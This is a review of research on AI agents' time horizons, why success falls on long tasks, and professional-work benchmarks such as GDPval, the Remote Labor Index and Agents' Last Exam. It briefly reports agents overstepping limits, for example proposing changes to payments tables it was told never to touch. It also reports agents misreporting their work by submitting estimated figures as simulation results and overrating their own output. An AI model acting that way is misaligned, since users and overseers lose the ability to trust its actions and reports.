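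This affects what the numbers mean more than it affects the trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. They also rated the AIs' ability without converting the ratings into human time, and the rescaled ratings were almost identical to METR's horizons. So the chart tracks overall ability on these tasks well, even where its figures in minutes or hours are wrong.

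The finding matters more for the newest models. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily on tasks longer than those in the January suite. If it barely rises again somewhere between ten and forty hours, models could have reached tasks that take a work week with only a modest gain in ability. If it rises unusually steeply there, the gain was larger than the chart suggests. Researchers can check this by plotting the new tasks' difficulty against their length, as Nguyen and Fithian recommend, provided the length estimates are reliable.

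In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human times would affect METR's time horizons. METR treats each time as exact, although it may be based on a few attempts or a guess. Accounting for this uncertainty widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, putting GPT-5's anywhere from one hour to just over five. Including the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

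The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, which doesn't change the growth rate. An error that varies with task difficulty could change it. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and the horizons of the models that can do them would be underestimated. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

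METR also defends its choice of an exponential trend, which fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Critics sometimes propose an S-shaped curve that levels off. METR replies that the data show no sign of a slowdown, so small changes in the data would greatly alter any estimate of where the curve levels off.

Time horizons don't explain why models fail on longer tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compared it with a formula in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. Both ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons, so a good fit to either curve is weak evidence about why models fail. Finding the cause requires other kinds of experiment. The horizons also depended on the choice of problems and human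 baseline, so they describe a model's performance on one benchmark, not a fixed property of the model.

### A week-long task and a week at work

METR rejects the conclusion that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do any job that consists of eight-hour days. One reason is that METR times people it compares to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time. For example, METR's staff fixed problems in their code 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. If that ratio also held for longer tasks, which nobody has shown, an experienced team member would take about two to eight hours to do a task that METR rates at 40.

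Another reason is that METR's tasks are much tidier than most work. Using their sixteen ratings of messiness, Kwa and colleagues found that models succeeded less often on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Length therefore understates the difficulty of work where goals are unclear or mistakes have serious consequences. But when the researchers split the tasks into two groups by messiness, they found that models had improved at similar rates on both. This suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it, although even the messier group contained only tasks that a computer could score.

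Automatic scoring may overstate the models' abilities. In research on code that passes its tests but is not ready to use, METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

Horizons also vary between fields. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The same model might complete month-long tasks in one field but only minutes-long tasks in another. A time horizon has little meaning where long tasks are no harder for AI than short ones, which may be the case in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and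 METR found the same problem with tasks about understanding videos.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between METR's tests and real research by comparing METR-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published from their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the models' scores on Epoch's capability index into time horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, so the ratios include any error in that conversion as well as the effect of messier work. They are better evidence that the gap is large than of its exact size.

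The measured horizon can also understate what agents can do on some work. Cotra points to AI agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run). These projects would take a person weeks or months, but agents managed them, with flaws, when their measured horizon was about twelve hours. She attributes this to how precisely such projects are specified. An agent can repeatedly test whether a compiler translates programs correctly. METR's tasks are somewhat less precisely specified, and a client's instructions are often much less so.

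Cotra also doubts that time horizons make sense for work lasting several weeks. Several people cannot usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long software project often divides into parts that different people can build at the same time. She suspects that most projects lasting many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. One of her colleagues has therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would stay short for work that divides easily.

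If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to take on projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the parts. Cotra thinks this might work surprisingly well for many software projects, partly because agents can keep far more thorough records than people have the patience for. But she doubts it will fully work, because people who understand a whole project notice things that a task list leaves out. Dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months.

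## Why success falls as work gets longer and less defined

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing a 100-step task in which every step must be right. Researchers call this compounding errors. It is the simplest reason success falls as tasks get longer, and it applies even when later steps are no harder than earlier ones.

Now suppose the agent still errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only one step in a thousand then leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of finishing rises to about 90%. Making a tenth as many errors would have the same effect, so detecting errors matters as much as avoiding them.

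Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the number of steps *H* that an agent can complete with success rate *s*, if it gets each step right with probability *p* and never repairs an error:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent with 98% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 34-step task. With 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and with 99.9%, 693 steps. Going from 98% to 99.9% would raise the score on a test of single steps by less than two percentage points, but it makes the task length about twenty times greater. Time horizons can therefore grow fast while scores on short tests barely change.

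The best models do not reach 99% even on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 such questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, the five averaged 86%. Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from misperceiving images, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so models probably fail less often on an ordinary step at work.

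### A constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of compounding to METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Success then declines as a radioactive substance decays:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

*S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. *T*₅₀ acts as a half-life, so the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by *T*₅₀. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

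Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the level the best AI systems reached in November 2026, has an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes.

GPT-5 did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than the constant-risk model predicts. Given GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the constant-risk model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure is 25 minutes. For an eight-hour task, it predicts a 9% chance of success, while METR's curve gives 26%.

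The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR ran each task six times and found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon of about two hours and never solved another third. If all tasks of that length were equally difficult, GPT-5 would have about a 50% chance of solving each one, and all six runs of a task would have the same result only about one time in thirty.

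A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce GPT-5's results even if the risk of failure is constant within each task. Suppose that GPT-5 has a half-life of 35 minutes on half of all tasks and 22 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is then 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 137 minutes, matching both of METR's figures. The hard tasks lower its success rate on short work, and the easy ones keep it from falling to zero on long work. Real tasks have more than two levels of difficulty, but the example shows that the poor fit does not rule out compounding errors.

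In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. A reanalysis of METR's data had suggested that the risk falls as a task proceeds, for every model. But combining tasks with different risks would produce the same pattern even if the risk did not fall within any single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that the success curves are compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. It finds no evidence in repeated runs of the same tasks that the risk falls.

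The curves do not show that errors compound, because a model without compounding explains the data about as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, much like a chess player's rating, and includes no steps at which errors could build up. In the simplest version, an agent's chance of success is *T*₅₀/(*T*₅₀ + *t*), where *t* is the task's length and *T*₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 34 minutes.

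The choice between these models matters most where work must be highly reliable. If the risk of failure falls during a task as fast as Ord now thinks is typical of AI agents, an agent that succeeds at 40-hour tasks 50% of the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about two minutes. If the risk stayed constant, it would reach 99% on tasks of about 35 minutes. Ord calls estimates at the 99% level "deeply uncertain".

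### Experiments on the causes

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons an agent may fail more often on long tasks: there are more chances to make an error, the individual steps may be harder, and the agent's earlier work may make its later work harder. To find out why agents fail, researchers have to change one feature of a task and hold the rest fixed.

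Peng and colleagues propose testing an agent on each stage of a task separately, with all earlier stages done correctly, then multiplying the success rates and comparing the result with the agent's success rate on the whole task. For example, an agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it does, compounding is enough to explain the lower success rate on the whole task. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something else has cut its success rate to about a quarter of what compounding predicts. They found no study that makes the full comparison, but several cover important parts of it.

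Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error.

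The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, which simple compounding does not predict. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers, putting more errors in some versions than in others. Models made more errors at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record still affected them. Because the researchers controlled the errors, this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones.

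However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training makes models aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern in front of them. The models may instead have ignored their earlier answers because the reasoning behind them was no longer in the record. Today's leading models also reason before answering, so this cause may matter much less than it did in 2025. The researchers saw similar spirals in 20% to 48% of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks, but they identified these by reading the runs, not by running an experiment.

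Models that reason before answering can make more mistakes on the same steps when the task is longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* describes tests with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next step. The 24-step chain was identical to the first half of the 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps.

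Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although doubling the lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments) for Qwen3-8B. When the researcher instead set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, errors fell back to the level of the short version. Dividing long work into pieces can therefore help if someone or something checks each result before the next piece begins. Both models are small and neither used tools, so the size of the effect in professional work is unknown.

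**Building on its own work.** The experiment closest to a real job involves software maintenance. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collected 304 real bugs from 54 software projects and arranged them into 100 chains, usually of three related bugs. In one condition, the agent started each repair from code in which the project's developers had fixed all the earlier bugs. In the other, it started from the code produced by its own earlier repairs.

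Across seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the developers' code and 36.5% when they started from code containing their own earlier repairs. Letting the agent keep its record of those repairs made almost no difference (36.9%), so the main problem was the state of the code. In one chain, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned. The agent's next repair was correct, but a test failed because the earlier one was incomplete.

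The success rate for whole chains fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. If successes were independent, a 36.5% success rate per bug would give only about a 5% chance of fixing three bugs in a row. Successes therefore cluster, probably because a good first repair gives the agent a sound base for the next one. Some chains are also easier than others, which would have a similar effect.

Jin and colleagues show that an agent's next task can be harder when it has to build on its own earlier work. The size of the drop in success is less certain because the tests were written for the developers' solutions, so an agent that fixes a bug in a different but valid way might fail a later test.

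### Unfinished work and false finishes

Other researchers have examined the records of failed runs. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. As tasks got longer, success usually held up at first and then dropped sharply. The length at which it dropped differed greatly between fields.

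An AI judge then sorted the failures into seven types. About 72% arose as the agent carried out the work, for example because it planned badly, misread an instruction or built on an earlier mistake. The rest came from memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. One agent was told never to touch the payments section of a database. It later proposed a clean-up that would remove an index (a lookup aid) from the payments tables, although the instruction was still in its record.

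These labels describe what went wrong but don't establish why. The judge assigns them after the run, and several can apply to the same one. The researchers checked the judge against one person on only 40 runs, though the two agreed well. Wang and colleagues predict that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix the main problems. The growth in time horizons since GPT-5 counts against this prediction, although better scaffolds may explain some of that growth.

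Peng and colleagues report that on a benchmark of very long software projects, scaffolds sometimes replaced an agent's history with a shorter summary. None of the 71 runs with such a replacement succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. The summaries may have lost vital information, or the agents that needed them may already have been struggling.

Failed runs help show whether agents can tell when they are finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long computing tasks, with partial credit for intermediate goals. The best model, Grok 4.5, completed 28.3% of the tasks. In 79% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent was still working when its time ran out, usually after 90 minutes. These runs had earned little credit on average, so the agents would rarely have finished with a few more minutes. But the benchmark measures speed as well as ability, and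 a longer limit might have changed the results.

In another 19% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent stopped early on its own. Most of these agents were far from finished, but in 14 runs the agent had earned at least three quarters of the credit. On one legal task, seven different models stopped at between 80% and 87%, each with about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues had hidden most of their checks, so an agent had to look for remaining faults without being told that any existed, much as a professional must before handing over a draft.

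Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. An agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, but when it rereads its own work it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. This is why the nine-in-ten repair rate in the opening example is much easier to reach in programming than in negotiation.

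### Training on results that a computer can check

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a scoring system marks each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. For code, a computer can run tests on thousands of attempts. A contract negotiation with a hospital can't be scored that quickly, and nobody can rerun it to see whether another opening offer would have worked better.

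Chen and colleagues report that a single pass or fail also becomes less informative as tasks get longer, both for training models and for testing them. If an agent takes 300 steps and the only score is a fail at the end, the score does not show which step was at fault. Researchers have responded by scoring intermediate steps, but somebody must then decide what counts as progress. If developers use the same assumptions in training and testing, the test may miss whatever the training got wrong.

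Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks could explain why agents do well on work that a computer can check and poorly on METR's tests of judgment. Ord notes that all the tasks behind METR's original time horizons were scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. But the link is still a conjecture, because judgment tasks may simply be harder, or human graders may be stricter than automatic ones. A good test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with many automatically scored tasks and one without, and compare them on work that has no answer key.

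### Missing context and tacit knowledge

An agent can also carry out every step correctly and still produce the wrong result because nobody told it something important. Wang and colleagues describe a request to list a company's "churned" users, meaning customers who have left. The agent listed everyone who had not logged in for 30 days, but the company defined churn differently. No check of the agent's database query would have revealed the mistake, since the query correctly found the users who fit the agent's definition.

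METR points out that most real work relies on earlier conversations, familiarity with existing material and tacit knowledge, which people use but haven't written down. A company can give an agent its definition of a churned user, but it is harder to pass on an experienced lawyer's sense that a hospital's "final" position is not final, because she may not be able to explain how she knows.

Missing facts probably do more harm on longer work, which depends on more facts and gives a wrong assumption more time to affect later steps. Running the agent again can fix a random slip, but it will not help if every run lacks the same fact. This may be why an agent never completes some tasks at work, whereas METR designs its test tasks to be self-contained.

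Context clearly matters for people, as the repairs to METR's code showed, but it is much less clear how much of AI agents' failure comes from lacking it. Kwa and colleagues found the link between messiness and failure by rating existing tasks, not by taking a clear task and making it vague, so messy tasks may be harder for other reasons as well. Researchers could isolate the effect of context by giving the missing background to only some agents.

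### Long work that succeeds because a checker exists

The strongest evidence that length alone does not make AI fail comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that this work has historically taken experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

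A computer can check these proofs, accepting a step only if it follows from the rules. The agent can therefore retry a wrong step before it damages the rest of the proof. Suppose an agent gets each step right only half the time but has a perfect checker and up to ten independent tries per step. It would complete 100 steps about 91% of the time, far more often than the 99% accurate agent that never catches its errors. Real tries are not fully independent, because an agent may fail the same step every time, but the example shows how much a checker can compensate for mistakes.

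Anthropic and Theorem did not give Claude the same work without the checker, so the project does not prove that the checker made the difference. The goals were also unusually precise. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, and it cannot show whether the library does what its users need.

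## Tests using commissioned professional projects

Most clients decide whether a floor plan or presentation is acceptable by looking at it, rather than by running a program on it. Three tests measure AI agents on finished products of this kind. Professionals supplied the projects, mostly from jobs they had already done. The agent receives the instructions and files and must submit the result.

In 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval, which compares AI work with an expert's. That year it also succeeded on 1.7% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the work must be good enough for a client to accept. Results on the third test, Agents' Last Exam, range from below 1% to above 70%, depending on the tasks and scoring rule.

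### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that OpenAI had professionals create from their own work. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience and came from 44 occupations. To choose the occupations, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and picked, within each, the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and the product that the professional delivered, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task takes an expert about seven hours, but half take four hours or less and the longest took 605 hours.

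For the published results, professionals graded 220 of the tasks. A grader from the task's occupation received the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The graders could sometimes guess which product came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

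Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its products as good as or better than the expert's. This figure counts every tie in the model's favour, so the model is slightly further from parity than it looks. Two equally good experts compared this way would each score above 50%. Epoch AI, which republishes GDPval results, shows wins alone by default and wins plus ties as an option.

OpenAI's own models had improved on GDPval at a fairly steady rate, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5, released 15 months later. At that pace they would have passed 50% in early 2026. OpenAI left GDPval out of the long table of results it published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so that table does not show whether the trend continued.

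GDPval-AA uses tasks that Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's, but it gives models Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings rank models against each other and do not show how often a model's work matches an expert's. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have put less work into each task.

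A model with a high win rate can also save experts little time. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as an expert, but an expert needed an average of 109 minutes to review a product, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that if experts try GPT-5 once and redo whatever falls short, they finish only 1.12 times as fast as they would alone. With GPT-4o, they would be slower than working alone. The estimate leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

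### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects bought mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for $41 on average. The researchers kept 240 projects after checking and cleaning them. These had taken people 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) and were worth over $140,000 in total. The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio and architecture.

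In one project, a client wanted to see their engagement ring with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone instead of its emerald-cut (rectangular) one. The input was a photograph with a table of specifications. The client asked for a new 3D model and photorealistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety gave this project to Claude Fable 5, among other models. Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including several for 3D design. It could take screenshots, click and type. It had up to 24 hours and a budget of $150. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and comparing them with the brief. The first agent revised its work until the second accepted it or the budget ran out.

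Three human evaluators independently read the brief, study the professional's version, open the AI's files and judge whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work. They forgive small flaws in the AI's version if the professional's has similar ones. The majority decides. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not accept it as finished work.

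The automation rate has risen quickly. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5% (6 of 240 projects). Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. In July 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8% (about 38 projects). The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives Fable 5's result as 16.1%, the figure first published, but the Center for AI Safety's page and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard both list 15.8%. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error would be about plus or minus five points, so chance cannot explain the rise. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

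#### How much the scaffold matters

Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. In 2025 the researchers capped spending at $30 per project, and the agents spent only $2.34 on average. One scaffold had a default time limit of an hour. By July 2026 the budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and agents had a whole day and a critic. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

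It did not report how an older model does under the new conditions, so it is hard to say how much of the rise comes from the models. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is more informative because both ran in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5's rate was nearly twice as high. Its larger budget mostly reflects its higher price per token. Still, $150 is not far below the $200 that the median project cost when a person did it.

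The 2025 results give a small example of the scaffold's effect. GPT-5 passed 1.7% of projects when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it used a mouse and keyboard on a virtual desktop, a difference of two projects. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that models could not yet make full use of graphical software.

#### How the projects failed

Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the faults found in about 400 evaluations of the 2025 models. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had several of these faults. One agent made an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next, or a drawing was a childlike arrangement of simple geometric shapes.

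Many of these faults would be obvious to anyone who looked at the result. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, particularly in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking closely at the result or trying it out. The few successes included sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. Agents can make charts by writing code, and image generators can produce a logo in one step.

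### Agents' Last Exam

Because human judges are slow and expensive, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam to grade professional work mostly by computer. The project, led by the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, such as manufacturing, finance and radiology. More than 250 experts contributed, many by submitting past projects that had taken them days or weeks. About 90% of the tasks are private, so developers cannot train on them.

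Scripts grade 93% of the published task types. They compare the agent's files with a hidden reference, for example by measuring the surface of a machined part or checking figures in a workbook. For the rest, an AI judge answers narrow questions, such as whether a texture has visible seams. In most tasks, an agent must meet a basic condition to score anything, and can then earn partial credit. The benchmark therefore produces a full-pass rate, which counts only tasks with full credit, and an average score, which includes partial credit.

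The public tasks fall into three overlapping tiers. Near-Term has tasks that current agents can partly complete, Full-Spectrum covers every field, and Last-Exam has the hardest tasks. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, had the highest overall full-pass rate, at 24.0%.

| Tier | Tasks | GPT-5.5's full-pass rate | GPT-5.5's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
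| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

Across the agents tested, the average full-pass rate on the Last-Exam tier was below 1%. Three months later, OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on "Agents' Last Exam" without stating the tier or scoring rule. That figure matches Astra's average score on the public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark. The leaderboard lists Astra's full-pass rate on those tasks as 34.2%. OpenAI also reported 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group that co-leads the benchmark, gives that figure as Sol's average score and puts its full-pass rate at 30.6%.

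GPT-5.5 had a full-pass rate of zero on the hardest tier, but its average score across all three tiers was about 42%. Most of the apparent jump from below 1% to 59.3% therefore comes from changing the tasks and the scoring rule. Models also improved between GPT-5.5 and Astra, with the overall full-pass rate rising by about 10 percentage points and the average score by about 17. The leaderboard does not break down Astra's result by tier, so all its full passes could have come from outside the hardest tier.

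By November 2026 the leading results had risen again. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a full-pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.6% and 73.1% on the same measures. This version uses a different set of 122 tasks. Astra's full-pass rate is about 8 points higher on it than on the first version, so the leaders' gains since June are partly due to the new tasks.

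Mixing the two measures can also distort comparisons between companies. A tracking site, LLM Reference's *agents last exam*, lists OpenAI's figure of 60.0 for GPT-6.1 Terra in the same column as Gemini 4 Argon's full-pass rate, which makes Terra look far ahead. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which uses the same measures for both models, Terra leads by less than two points in full passes and less than one point in average score.

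#### What partial credit means

Work can earn partial credit without being usable, so an average score of 59.3% is not the share of work that is ready to use. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to simulate how molten plastic fills a mould and report pressures, forces and times. It set up the software correctly and submitted a results file, which earned 0.476 out of 1. But some of the numbers were the agent's estimates, not results from a completed simulation. Before using the file, an engineer would have to find out which numbers came from the simulation, and the easiest way would be to run it again.

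Full-pass rates, by contrast, can understate an agent's ability. An agent that gets one of ten values slightly wrong fails the task, although a colleague might correct the error in a minute. The two measures are more informative together. Astra's scores on the first version suggest that it often gets a substantial part of a task right without completing it.

Sun and colleagues attribute about three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and conclude that it lacked specialist knowledge more than the ability to carry out steps. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that most failures on long computing tasks arose while the agent was carrying out the work. The difference may come from the tasks, since knowing how to use a database does not help an agent choose settings for a plastics factory. The two groups also define their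 categories of failure differently.

The scaffold affected the results here too. Opus 4.7 fully passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another coding tool. But the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice among well-made scaffolds.

### Why one model can score 39% and 1.7%

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts in 44 occupations | Mostly freelancers on Upwork | Experts in 55 fields |
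| Time a person needs | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average | Often days or weeks |
| Grader | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators | Mostly scripts |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the expert's work | Acceptable to a reasonable client | Full credit |
| Best results | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025), 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | 24.0% (GPT-5.5, June 2026), 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026, new tasks) |

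GDPval may have the easier standard, because a model only has to match an expert's work, which may have faults of its own. The graders also agreed with each other just 71% of the time. Such disagreement tends to pull win rates towards the middle, so a weak model wins some comparisons by luck.

But GDPval's standard is stricter in another way, because work can lose to an expert's and still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine GPT-5's losing products. Most often, these experts found the work acceptable but not as good as the original expert's. In 23% of the ratings, they preferred GPT-5's version. In about 29%, they rated the work bad or catastrophic, including 3% catastrophic. If these ratings are right, roughly four fifths of GPT-5's products on GDPval were usable. Counting acceptable work as a success would therefore have raised GPT-5's result and widened the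 contrast with 1.7%. Employers may have other standards. Epoch AI, for instance, asks whether an AI's work is as good as it would expect from its own staff.

The kind of work explains much more. GDPval's tasks come from office occupations, and many of the products are documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a language model can make by writing text or code. Mazeika and colleagues describe the tasks as writing, web searching, administration and other work that many professions share. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, animation, audio and 3D work.

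The Remote Labor Index also excludes content writing and related categories, because AI could already complete many of those projects and including them would have revealed little. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it means that 15.8% is not an estimate of the share of all freelance work that AI can do. That share could be higher because of this exclusion, or lower because the test also omits jobs that require talking to clients, working in a team or waiting for results, such as improving a site's position in search engines.

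File types make the difference larger. Half of the GDPval tasks in the graded set require just one file. One architecture project in the Remote Labor Index calls for three bathroom designs, each with at least three images, a materials board and a 3D source file, as well as six furniture layouts, detailed plans of the chosen layout and a clean tracing of an old floor plan. A submission can fail for omitting one important part, and all the parts must show the same apartment. To check such files, an agent also has to open them in the right software. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, but agents usually tried to do the job with commands instead.

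The length of a project probably matters less than the averages suggest. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall with length, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons. An agent may be unable to transcribe music that a skilled person can transcribe quickly, but it can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Length may still make a project harder, but differences between kinds of work hide any such effect.

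Both tests give agents nearly everything they need, so the completeness of the instructions does not explain the gap, though it may raise the results on both. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Many real clients begin with something closer to the short version, although a freelancer can ask them questions. Unlike the simulated jobs that some researchers use, both tests also treat each project separately, so a mistake in one, such as a bad floor plan, never causes trouble in the next.

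### Whether graders reward appearance

A busy grader may notice a report's polish before its wrong total, and GDPval's results give some support to this worry. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first and stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 ranked lower but stood out for accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues also wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and check them for visual faults. According to the researchers, the prompt removed stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs and raised its win rate by five points, although they also changed the scaffold so that GPT-5 picked the best of four attempts.

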